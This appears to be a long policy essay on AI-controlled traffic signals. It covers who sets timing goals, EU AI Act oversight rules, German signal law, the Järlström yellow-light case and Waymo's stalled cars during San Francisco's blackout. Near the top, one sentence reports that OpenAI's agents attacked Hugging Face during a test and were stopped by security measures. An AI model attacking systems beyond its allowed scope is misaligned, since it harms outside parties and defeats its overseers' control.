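The slow-adoption claim holds up fairly well for jobs and the economy, but much less well for the delegation of particular tasks. Evidence from software companies cannot settle whether the claim still holds where mistakes are dangerous, which is the question that matters most for traffic signals.

Slow adoption also does not protect against systems that do damage before anyone adopts them. The 2025 essay says that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early tests and not be deployed. However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. People stopped them with ordinary security measures, which is consistent with the essay's view.

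Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in May that criminals, too, can use AI without waiting for organisations to change. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by helping hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their systems before attackers do. They admit that the American government is bad at this. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling for "serious reforms" to the institutions they rely on for stability, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), and had founded a research organisation to study how to carry out those reforms.

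## Does automating signal timing transfer authority?

The four views disagree partly about whether people lose power when they automate a decision. AI-run traffic signals are a good test case because each decision is small and it is usually possible to find out who makes it.

Four systems cover most of the range from suggesting signal timings to controlling the signals. Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has controlled signals in Pittsburgh since 2012. Google's Green Light sends cities suggestions for retiming their signals. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, a group of AI agents has been writing and issuing timing plans since June 2026. The City of Moreton Bay, a council north of Brisbane, plans to let AI choose the order of the green lights at one junction in Petrie.

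| | Surtrac | Green Light | Chaoyang | Petrie (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the lights | Controllers | Controllers | Controllers | New controller |
| Setting the timing plan | Software, every second | City engineers, on Google's advice | AI agents | Controller and AI |
| Choosing the goal | The city, within what the designers built | The city, though Google chooses what to suggest | Traffic police, with a supplier's software | The council, with a supplier's software |
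| Overriding | City staff and police | City staff and police | Traffic police | Not yet described |
| Replacing or removing the system | The city | The city | City authorities | The council |
| Measuring the results | Its developers | Google | Not stated | No results yet |

Published accounts say little about overrides, so the entries for the three working systems assume normal practice at signals.

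### Who writes the timing plan

Surtrac treats a junction as a machine that can do one job at a time. Each job is a group of approaching vehicles detected by cameras, and the software looks for the order that causes the least waiting. For example, two cars on a side street need 4 seconds of green, while ten cars on the main road will arrive in 5 seconds and need 20. Changing the lights takes 4 seconds. If the side street goes first, the main road gets its green after 8 seconds, so its ten cars wait about 3 seconds each, or 30 vehicle-seconds. If the main road goes first, the two cars wait 29 seconds each, or 58 vehicle-seconds, so the software lets the side street go first.

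The real software does this with many more groups and recalculates every second. Each junction makes its own plan and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of incoming traffic. The plans run without human approval, which would be impossible at that speed.

Chaoyang's agents work more slowly. The fullest account, Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), describes five agents, which handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and assessment. The diagnosis agent looks for more than 30 kinds of event, such as a queue backing up into the previous junction, and works out the cause. The optimisation agent writes a new timing plan and the control agent puts it into effect. If many vehicles are still queuing when a green light ends, the junction upstream can release its traffic in batches.

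This description comes from the supplier, China TransInfo, and does not mention an officer approving each plan. The newspaper adds only that the city's traffic authorities guided the project. Officers used to watch the worst junctions at rush hour and change the lights by hand when necessary. The agents now check the whole area every 15 to 20 minutes. 新京报 (Beijing News)'s commentary *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) supports the change because officers will have more time for accidents, emergencies and children walking to school. New York gave a similar reason for installing timers a century ago, but its timers followed plans that people had written.

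Approving every change would be difficult even at this slower pace. A system in Haidian, another Beijing district, can produce about 200 sets of timing adjustments within 50 seconds, according to 人民網日本語版's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026), a report on the Japanese site of the People's Daily. An officer who spent ten seconds on each set would need more than half an hour. The adjustments are small, though, lengthening the green at a busy junction by 1 to 15 seconds.

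At Petrie, the council plans to replace the controller as well as the software. City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) explains that Australian signals have used phase-based control since the 1980s, giving green lights to fixed groups of movements. For example, northbound and southbound traffic might always go together. The new controller will manage each movement separately, so if nobody is heading south, it could stop that direction early and let northbound drivers turn across it. Four cameras and two lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, will detect who is waiting. A council spokesperson said in iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI* that the controller and the AI would determine the best sequence.

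Google's Green Light project leaves signal timing decisions to engineers, who can reject any of its recommendations. Google uses driving patterns from Google Maps to model a junction and recommend changes, according to *Mobilitate urbană cu AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. By May 2025, the project covered 114 junctions in Boston and operated in 18 cities.

The line between advising and deciding is less clear in a newer service from Amap, a Chinese navigation company. According to *高德发布“云控红绿灯”系统*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Amap now gives Beijing's traffic police real-time timing advice for nearly 100 junctions. Its app can show drivers that the green light ahead has just been extended by 10 seconds. If officers are approving changes that quickly, they can hardly be considering each one carefully.

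### How good are the reported results?

Surtrac's best-known figures come from a pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood. The team that built the system reported in 2013 that it cut average travel time by more than 25 per cent and waiting by 40 per cent. Mirjalili (2026) cites the same results in *AI-powered traffic lights trialled*, an article about Petrie, to illustrate what AI signals can do. But they are a poor guide to what will happen in Petrie, because that trial involves a different system at a single junction.

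Google estimates that Green Light's recommendations could, at best, cut stops at junctions by 30 per cent and emissions there by 10 per cent.

Drivers on Chaoyang Road pass 58 sets of lights on a round trip. Outside rush hour, they used to stop 18 or 19 times and now stop 7 or 8 times, a fall of roughly 60 per cent, 北京日报 reported about two months after the agents began operating. According to the same report, stops on Chaoyang's main roads fell by only 25.2 per cent, and delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15 per cent on average and 30 per cent at best. These figures can all be right, because a fixed plan wastes the most green time when roads are quiet, so new timing can help most then. But the report omits who took the measurements and how many trips the round-trip figure covers. One of the five agents assesses the system's own plans, and the published figures may or may not come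 from it.

None of these headline results comes from a named outside evaluator. They also compare the new system with the previous timing, which may have been poor. At one Beijing junction, for example, Amap recommended only a different division of the existing green time, and reported 15.6 per cent more traffic getting through and 23.3 per cent less time spent stopped. If those figures are right, an engineer with good traffic counts might have achieved much the same in an afternoon. A fairer test would compare AI with a recently updated fixed or actuated plan.

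Early gains may also fade. Playtech points out that when a road gets faster, drivers who had been avoiding it come back, and some people who took the bus start driving. Two months is probably too short to see much of this.

The Petrie trial should last long enough, but it has produced no results and apparently has not begun. In July 2026 the council said it would start later in the year, and there seems to have been no news of a start since. The first site will run for 12 months. The council then plans to try more complex junctions and write a business case, and expects to finish in early 2029. ACS's *AI-powered traffic lights to free up congested roads* puts the cost of the first site at about A$170,000 and names the supplier as Swarco, which claims its technology can cut waiting by more than 10 per cent.

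Even a good result at Petrie would be hard to interpret, because the council is changing the sensors and the controller at the same time and shortening the all-red period, when every direction has to wait. In the earlier worked example, reducing the time lost at each change from 4 seconds to 3 would shorten the best cycle from 57 seconds to 47 without any AI. Researchers from Queensland University of Technology could help separate these effects, but they are part of the project, so they are not independent. *Could AI control traffic lights*, by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, describes the first site as a low-traffic junction, so the trial there may involve few hard choices between road users.

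### Counting vehicles or counting people

When demand exceeds a road's capacity, signal timing can only determine who waits. In an example from Playtech, 3,000 vehicles an hour head for a road that can carry 2,000. No algorithm can get the other 1,000 through, and where the software holds them depends on what it is designed to reduce.

Suppose 20 cars carrying 24 people are approaching a junction on the main road. A bus and 4 cars, carrying about 45 people in total, are on the side street. Traffic on one road has to wait 15 seconds.

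| | Main road waits | Side street waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay | 20 × 15 = 300 vehicle-seconds | 5 × 15 = 75 vehicle-seconds |
| Person delay | 24 × 15 = 360 person-seconds | 45 × 15 = 675 person-seconds |

Software that minimises vehicle delay gives the main road the green, because holding the side street causes only a quarter as much vehicle delay as holding the main road. Software that minimises person delay gives the side street the green instead. The traffic, sensors and AI quality are the same in both cases, and a better algorithm would only make the chosen answer more reliable.

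Many systems cannot count passengers, so an agency might tell the software to treat a bus as several cars. If the bus counted as ten, the side street would have the equivalent of 14 cars against 20 on the main road, which would still get priority. The bus would have to count as 17 cars to change the outcome. That number would be too high later in the evening, when the same bus might carry 10 passengers and the side street would have about 15 people in all. A policy of "priority for buses" could therefore have no effect or too much, depending on how many cars a bus counts as, a setting few councillors will ever see.

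Both ways of counting can neglect someone who is alone. Stopping the main road's 24 people for 15 seconds adds 360 person-seconds of delay, while keeping one pedestrian waiting for another five minutes adds only 300. If the traffic is just as heavy five minutes later, the signal will keep her waiting again. A limit on how long anybody can wait would prevent this, but somebody has to add it as a separate goal.

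Mirjalili, a professor of artificial intelligence at Torrens University Australia, thinks deciding whose time matters most is harder than building the technology. He imagines a junction near a school at 8:30 in the morning, with a queue of cars, a full school bus, a cyclist and children waiting to cross. An AI system can reduce the total wait, but it still has to put somebody first. He adds that always putting cars first will keep more people driving, while serving buses and pedestrians better may slowly make the city depend less on cars. He therefore says an AI signal could act as a "quiet urban planner", and wants councils to settle their public goals before they buy one.

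In a trial at Manly, in Sydney, the state government used adaptive signals and thermal cameras with a different goal, which was to move pedestrians safely. Ferry crowds there can increase the number of people at a crossing from a dozen to more than a thousand within minutes. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports that 34 per cent fewer people stepped out on the flashing red man. This figure also comes from the operator, and it does not show whether drivers waited longer. But the government chose to measure pedestrian behaviour, whereas nearly all the figures from Pittsburgh, Google and Chaoyang describe vehicles.

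Mirjalili's argument applies to older signals too. Engineers who used Webster's formula were also putting drivers' time first, even if they never thought of it as planning the city. AI makes the choice harder to see. Under a fixed plan, a resident can find out that the main road gets 30 seconds of green and the side street 22, and can object. Surtrac uses a rule to work out a new division of green time every second, so the resident has no fixed division to object to.

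Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, warns in the Cosmos article *AI-based traffic control gets the green light* that a system able to identify road users might favour the rich over the poor, or those who pay over those who do not. Surtrac's cameras reportedly cannot read number plates, and the Petrie sensors are meant to distinguish cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians rather than individuals. Walsh's concern applies more to navigation companies, which already have data from individual phones, but nothing in Amap's announcement suggests that it favours particular customers.

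### Does authority stay with whoever sets the goal?

The junction example supports the relaxed view of automated timing. A council that switched from counting vehicles to counting people could change who waits at hundreds of junctions without adjusting a light or writing a timing plan. On this view, the council still makes the decision that matters, even though software has taken over a calculation. Greene makes a similar point about the walking robot, whose operator chooses where it goes but not where it puts its feet.

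Brisbane's own AI pilot, which is separate from the one at Petrie, is designed roughly this way. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Австралия выделит средства на проект по управлению светофорами с помощью ИИ* (2026), relaying a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, says the pilot will cover 37 of the city's busiest junctions for six months from early 2027. Cameras will identify road users and software will calculate the best signal sequence. Staff in the traffic centre will keep control of the system and can set priorities between cars, public transport, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. If they use this power, they will have more control over who waits than they had with timers.

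The main difficulty with this view is that the software's goal has to be set in numbers, while public bodies usually state their goals in words. Moreton Bay's mayor, Peter Flannery, said the Petrie system could give priority to heavier flows of vehicles, including public transport. The council also said the system could prioritise buses and cyclists. These aims conflict at the junction in the example, where the heavier flow is on the main road and the bus is on the side street. Someone has to decide how many cars a bus should count as. If the council does not, Swarco's software will use its default figure, and the supplier will have set a small part of transport policy without being asked to.

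The University of Melbourne's *Smart corridor improves traffic flow for fairer roads* says that Melbourne's junctions currently prioritise cars, with signals set to minimise delay and get as many vehicles through as possible. Dr Nassir, a researcher quoted in the article, calls cars with one occupant the least efficient way to use the road system. People, not AI, chose to prioritise cars and left that default in place, but a new system given the same goal will achieve it more effectively.

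The limits of a supplier's data can also influence a city's decisions. Navigation data describe drivers with smartphones well, as Playtech notes, but contain less information about people who are walking, using a wheelchair or waiting for a bus without an app open. A city using Green Light can turn down any suggestion, but it may never receive one that would help people missing from the data. Having engineers approve each change does not solve this problem, because they can only approve or reject the suggestions they receive.

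Amap also has a commercial interest. Its advice improves as more drivers use its app, and it uses the app to tell them that Amap and the police are helping them get through faster. According to IT之家, the police have also given the company signal data from more than 5,000 junctions, which makes its countdowns to the next green more accurate. At one junction, Amap recommended a separate green for southbound traffic and reported that average stopping time fell by 28.9 per cent. The announcement describes messages for drivers who gain green time but none for people whose wait gets longer. All this gives Amap reasons to prefer goals that please drivers, but it doesn't prove that the company has changed the police's goals.

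An opaque model would make such influence harder to detect. An engineer can check a formula that adds up waiting time, but a trained model may contain no single number for the value of a bus. The agency could still test the model by replaying a day's recorded traffic under different settings and comparing who waits. It would need a contract that allows the test and staff who know which groups to look for.

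Better sensors could also give public bodies more authority over the goals of signal timing. A loop of wire in the road detects vehicles but cannot easily tell a full bus from a van, and it does not detect pedestrians. A council with cameras that can distinguish them can choose whom to prioritize in ways that earlier councils could not. But it gains authority in practice only if it sets those priorities itself.

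Software has clearly taken over setting the timing plan in Pittsburgh and Chaoyang, and will do so at Petrie if the trial goes ahead. There is much weaker evidence that it has also taken over deciding what the timing should prioritize. The best evidence would be a case where an agency asked for different priorities and its supplier could not or would not provide them. The accounts of these four systems describe no such case, but they also do not describe any agency making such a request.

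## Who is legally answerable for an automated signal?

If an AI system times a junction's signals badly and somebody gets hurt, the road agency, the software's supplier and the operator on duty can each blame another. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives duties to a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and to its deployer, which uses it. For a traffic signal, the provider would usually be a company such as Swarco and the deployer a city or a road authority. Most of these duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so they would cover signal software only if it belongs in that class.

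### When signal software is high-risk

The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The Act does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so it does not cover an ordinary timer or actuated controller, and it probably would not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme.

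The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them, even if it has some other purpose. Software used solely to improve performance or convenience does not normally qualify, but it does if a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

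The most detailed guidance on traffic lights is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the EU's executive published in May. It includes these examples from road traffic:

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
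| Gives some road users priority and tells drivers how long a light will last | Yes | A malfunction could cause crashes or gridlock, or block ambulances |
| Analyses traffic and offers ideas for improving its flow | No | It does not directly trigger changes, and traffic can run without it |
| Predicts when equipment will need maintenance | No | It is one precaution among several |

Surtrac and the Chaoyang agents would probably be high-risk if a European city used them, because they send their plans directly to the lights. The Commission would assess Chaoyang's five agents as a single system, since they work together for one purpose. Google's Green Light looks more like the analysis platform, because engineers decide whether to change anything.

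A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve its system's output. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does a narrow or preparatory task. Advice like Amap's is therefore hard to classify, since officers may be accepting it within seconds.

A supplier could also argue that the conflict monitor keeps its software out of the class, because the Commission, in its draft, tells people to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. But the monitor would not stop the software from causing gridlock or trapping an ambulance in a queue, which the Commission also counts as dangers. The argument is therefore weak for a large network of busy junctions, though it might work for one quiet crossroads.

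In the Commission's view, signal software is high-risk only if the national government has also identified the road authority or traffic-system operator using it as critical, under a separate directive on essential services. The same software could therefore be high-risk in a capital city but not in a small town. The Commission does not expect critical bodies to reveal their status to suppliers, so residents may struggle to find out which rules apply to the lights on their street.

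None of this guidance is binding. Its general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published its examples before the July amendments changed the definition of a safety component, so it may have to revise them. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. That version had apparently not appeared by 12 November, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidance a draft.

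### What human oversight requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and to stop it in a safe state, which at a junction could be a fixed signal plan or flashing red. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

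Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A city that bought a system with a well-designed stop button but assigned nobody to monitor the system would break this rule.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. One reason was that the technical standards, which would give companies a recognised way to comply, were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management. The deadline is later for systems already in use by December 2027. If a public authority uses one, the authority and its supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly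 change its design first.

Some of the EU AI Act's protections for the public will not cover traffic signals. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer uses most kinds of high-risk AI to make a decision that seriously affects them, such as one about their welfare benefits, but it exempts the infrastructure category, which includes road traffic. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, with the same exemption.

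These exceptions are reasonable for individual red lights, since no city could explain each one to everybody who stopped. They make less sense for a timing policy that leaves the same pedestrians waiting every day. The Act also lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine its public authorities, and it leaves other laws to determine who compensates someone injured at a junction.

### Having the power to intervene and being able to

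A traffic-centre operator may have full legal power to override any junction in the city but be unable to use it in time. She first has to learn that something is wrong. If she watches 200 junctions and spends 30 seconds on each, she checks each one only every 100 minutes. She then has to understand the problem well enough to know whether intervening would help, and she needs another timing plan ready. If the software replans every second, she cannot reverse one decision before the next arrives, so she has to limit the system or switch it off.

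If an overseer's manager blames her for every queue that forms after she turns the AI off, but never for a queue that the AI causes, she will learn to leave it on. The requirement that overseers have authority and support is meant to address this kind of problem, but it is much easier for an inspector to check that a stop button works than whether staff feel free to press it.

Someone can also be able to intervene without having the legal power to do so. The intruder in the Michigan security study could change the lights, and a supplier with a remote connection might be able to change signal timing across a whole city overnight. If the contract does not say when the supplier may do this and does not require a record of each change, the city could be answerable for a decision it did not know about.

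### Whose order is a red light?

German administrative law has a simpler answer, which is much older than the AI Act. German lawyers call a public authority's binding decision on a particular matter an administrative act. If the decision applies to a whole group, such as everyone approaching a junction, they call it a general order. The courts treat each light signal as a general order. A controller switches the lamp, but the red light is legally an order from the road authority, just as a constable's raised hand would be.

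In *Kein Anordnungsanspruch auf Abänderung einer bestehenden Ampelschaltung* (2023), the Bayreuth Administrative Court in Bavaria confirmed as settled case law that a traffic signal is legally an order from the responsible authority. The case did not involve AI, but the reasoning depends on whose order the light represents, not on how a machine timed it. It should therefore apply equally to a timer and to an AI system. An authority could not defend an unlawful signal by saying that the software had chosen it. Whether the authority would also have to pay for any damage is a separate question.

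The German parliament's research service explains in a paper on pedestrian signals that the order a signal gives has to be clear (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2023). An AI system can easily satisfy this rule, because it concerns what people at the junction have to do. A red light is clear even if nobody can explain why the signal showed it at that moment.

A signal is an official act, so people can challenge it in court, but the Bayreuth case shows that this may achieve little. In July 2023 the authorities closed a bridge for repairs, and a local man had to take a route with more traffic lights. He objected to waiting at two of them on his way home from work shortly after five in the morning. He asked the court to order that the lights at one junction and two level crossings run for shorter hours, and not at all on Sundays, until he retired the following April.

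The court refused, for several reasons. The time limit for challenging a signal starts when a road user first comes across it, and he had probably known about these lights for years. He had not asked the city to change them before going to court. He had also complained only of inconvenience, whereas the law required a specific danger. Even if he had shown one, he would normally have been entitled only to a proper decision by the authority, not to the timing he wanted. The court added that drivers must sometimes wait at a quiet junction for safety. He had to pay the costs.

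Adaptive control could complicate the time limit. The court relied on the city's statement that the lights had run unchanged for about 15 years. An adaptive system may change its timing every day, and the decision does not settle whether a new pattern would give drivers another chance to object. A city might face challenges indefinitely if it did, but otherwise residents could lose their right to contest a timing pattern before the software had produced it.

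Challenging the software itself could be harder for a resident. In VG München's *Unzulässigkeit einer Klage auf Austausch der Streuscheiben bei Fußgängerampeln* (2021), a Munich court rejected a claim to restore the conventional lenses on pedestrian signals, because replacing the lenses would not change what the signals ordered people to do. By the same reasoning, a court might refuse to hear a complaint that a city had replaced its engineers' plans with AI, unless the complainant could point to a change in the lights.

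### The man who checked the yellow light

Mats Järlström, an Oregon resident trained as an electrical engineer, spent years disputing a human-written rule for timing yellow lights. In May 2013 a red-light camera in Beaverton caught his wife clearing a junction a tenth of a second late, according to Reason's *Oregon Man Fined for Doing Math Without a License Speaks Out*. Järlström looked up the city's timing formula and decided that it was wrong for drivers who were turning.

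On a level road, the standard formula is:

Y = t + v / 2a

Y is the length of the yellow, t is the driver's reaction time, v is the speed of the approaching car and a is how quickly it slows when braking. With a reaction time of 1 second, a speed of 44 feet per second (30 miles an hour) and a braking rate of 10 feet per second squared, the yellow should last 1 + 44/20, or 3.2 seconds.

The formula protects a driver who is just too close to stop. She travels 44 feet while reacting and would need another 96.8 feet to brake, so if she is less than 140.8 feet from the line when the light turns yellow, she has to keep going. At a steady 44 feet per second, she covers 140.8 feet in 3.2 seconds and reaches the line just before the light turns red.

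A driver who is about to turn cannot keep up that speed. She has to slow down before the corner, so she takes longer to cover the same distance. Järlström's correction adds her speed on entering the junction, u:

Y = t + (v − u) / a + u / 2a

If she enters the junction at 22 feet per second (15 miles an hour), the yellow should last 1 + 22/10 + 22/20 = 4.3 seconds. The table covers both drivers from the moment the light changes.

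| Stage | Driver going straight | Driver turning |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting | 44 feet in 1.0 second | 44 feet in 1.0 second |
| Slowing for the corner | None | 72.6 feet in 2.2 seconds |
| Covering the remaining distance | 96.8 feet in 2.2 seconds | 24.2 feet in 1.1 seconds |
| Total | 140.8 feet in 3.2 seconds | 140.8 feet in 4.3 seconds |

With a 3.2-second yellow, the turning driver would enter the intersection 1.1 seconds after the light turned red, even though she was too close to stop and slowed sensibly for the corner. A camera would record her as breaking the law. The correction gives the same answer as the standard formula when u equals v, so it changes nothing for drivers going straight.

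A longer yellow can make the whole signal cycle longer. In the earlier Webster example, adding 1.1 seconds of yellow to each phase would raise the best cycle from 57 seconds to 68 if drivers made no use of the extra time. Where turning traffic shares a light with traffic going straight, both get the longer yellow. An agency could reasonably weigh the longer cycle against the risk to turning drivers, but it would first have to acknowledge that the standard formula left those drivers out.

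### A fine for doing the calculation

Beaverton's council repeatedly rebuffed Järlström, so he wrote to the state board that licenses engineers. The board had no interest in his ideas, but it investigated him for two years and fined him $500. The Institute for Justice, the non-profit law firm that represented him, says the fine was for practising engineering without a licence, and that he risked thousands of dollars more in fines and up to a year in jail if he kept criticising traffic lights. The National Society of Professional Engineers says in *Federal Court Ruling Preserves Professional Engineer Designation* that the board fined him for calling himself an engineer in letters and interviews.

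Järlström sued the board in 2017, arguing that it had violated his right to free speech. *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit* (Wilson, 2019), written for Järlström's lawyers, reports that a federal magistrate judge, Stacie Beckerman, ruled largely in his favour on 28 December 2018. Her permanent injunction protects his right to discuss his theories about traffic lights and to describe himself as an engineer.

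In its own account, the board emphasises that the court did not find any section of its governing law unconstitutional (OSBEELS, 2019). The board had already withdrawn its order against him, chosen not to dispute the injunction, and said it would no longer pursue unregistered people just for calling themselves engineers. Oregon still requires a licence for professional engineering work, so under the ruling an unlicensed critic may check a city's formula but may not design its signals.

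The case settled what Järlström could say about yellow lights, but it did not decide whether Beaverton's were too short. In 2020, nearly seven years after his wife's ticket, Järlström persuaded the Institute of Transportation Engineers to update its 55-year-old formula for timing yellow lights to account for turning drivers, according to the Institute for Justice (2020). But the institute publishes guidance and cannot compel a road agency to use longer yellows.

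Throughout the dispute, everyone knew that people had set the length of the yellow light, and Järlström could look up their formula and test it with a few lines of algebra. He still struggled to get anyone in authority to discuss whether the formula was right. If a trained AI model had set the timing, he might have had no formula to check.

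## Can people take over again?

People may want to take over from a machine that is working but doing something they dislike, one that has broken down, or one they no longer want. A city can be good at handling one of these cases and bad at the others. Overriding a working signal requires someone who notices the problem and can reach the controls. Handling a failed signal requires a fallback that does not depend on the same equipment. Removing a signal permanently requires money, political agreement and another way to decide who goes first.

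### A city without signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity. Traffic lights went dark, the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home, and police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. The last customers got their power back early on 23 December, according to the utility, PG&E (2025).

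Drivers in California are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everybody stops and then takes turns. This rule was the main fallback. If a third of a city's 1,000 signals went dark, directing traffic at all the dark ones would take more than 300 officers at once. Police can concentrate on the worst junctions because drivers manage the rest with a rule they learned before they got their licences. Taking turns is slow, but it needs no electricity and nobody has to switch it on.

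Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported in a state filing that it had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area at some point that afternoon or evening (Waymo, 2026). Its software follows the same four-way-stop rule, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes the software sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer.

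### Why a working rule produced a queue

The arrangement worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers took longer to arrive. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

On an ordinary day, cars run into confusing situations at different times, so a small staff can look after a large fleet. A blackout puts hundreds of cars in the same situation within a few hours. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests for help a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute, so after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 11 minutes. The delay grows even though the staff are working as fast as before and every car is following its instructions.

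Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a bad system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff would alone. He also noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking one another, so answering the wrong request first might not free any of them. Other experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo later blamed the number of requests.

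The published figures don't fully explain the backlog. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that in March Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If all 70 were working and each request took a minute, they could answer 70 requests a minute. Even if all 7,000 crossings happened before the service stopped and each needed confirmation, requests would have averaged only about 24 a minute. Perhaps far fewer people were on duty, or requests took much longer or came in a sharp peak, or Smith is right about how the company assigned them. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to operating vehicles, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

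Waymo counted 1,593 occasions when a car stopped for at least two minutes and could not continue without help. Not all of these were at dark signals, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. With 829 cars in the area, the count averages just under two stops per car, though SFCTA and KQED both reported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

### When the emergency line is busy too

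The share of stops that ended well is a poor measure of the harm, because a single car can block a street. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked firefighters' route to a fire. Seven of the incidents blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

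Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency services and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. That day, the city received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual.

Firefighters can try to direct a stranded car with hand signals. If that fails, they contact the company, whose staff can move the car remotely or release it for a firefighter to drive. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the emergency line. The event that stopped the cars therefore also delayed the people who needed to override them. By contrast, a police officer can turn off a traffic signal from a panel in its cabinet without calling the manufacturer.

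San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked her to take the cars off the road. That worked with one company that evening, but it is not an established procedure for taking back control.

### New rules and a second failure

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces how often they request help. It has therefore given its software more freedom at each junction to keep better control of the fleet. That is sensible if the cars handle dark junctions well. The 7,000 crossings suggest they do, although people had confirmed some of them.

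On 28 April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, tell their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message, and give emergency crews access to a manual override. Remote staff must also meet new standards. The announcement does not mention the blackout, and some of the rules carry out a 2024 law, so they are not a finding about what went wrong. The public account of the backlog still comes mainly from Waymo and the city.

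San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and for joint exercises to test them. Two specialists in automated driving, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, also want to require further permits once a company's fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Checking one car would not have revealed this problem, because it occurs only when multiple cars have to queue.

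The cars caused trouble again on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to watch the city's fireworks. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and some removals took three or four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations after recent Waymo*. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) describes a letter to the state in which Lurie cited reports that manual overrides for public-safety staff "did not work as designed". If those second-hand reports were right, emergency crews had a legal right to override the cars but could not rely on the overrides working.

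### Noticing that the machine is wrong

People in San Francisco could see that the lights were out, but a signal with bad timing looks much like one that is working well, so someone has to judge that the timing is wrong. Automation bias makes that judgment harder. Most experiments on this bias come from medicine and aviation, so they apply to traffic staff only by analogy.

In 2023, the journal *Radiology* published one of the clearest studies, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right grade.

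| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
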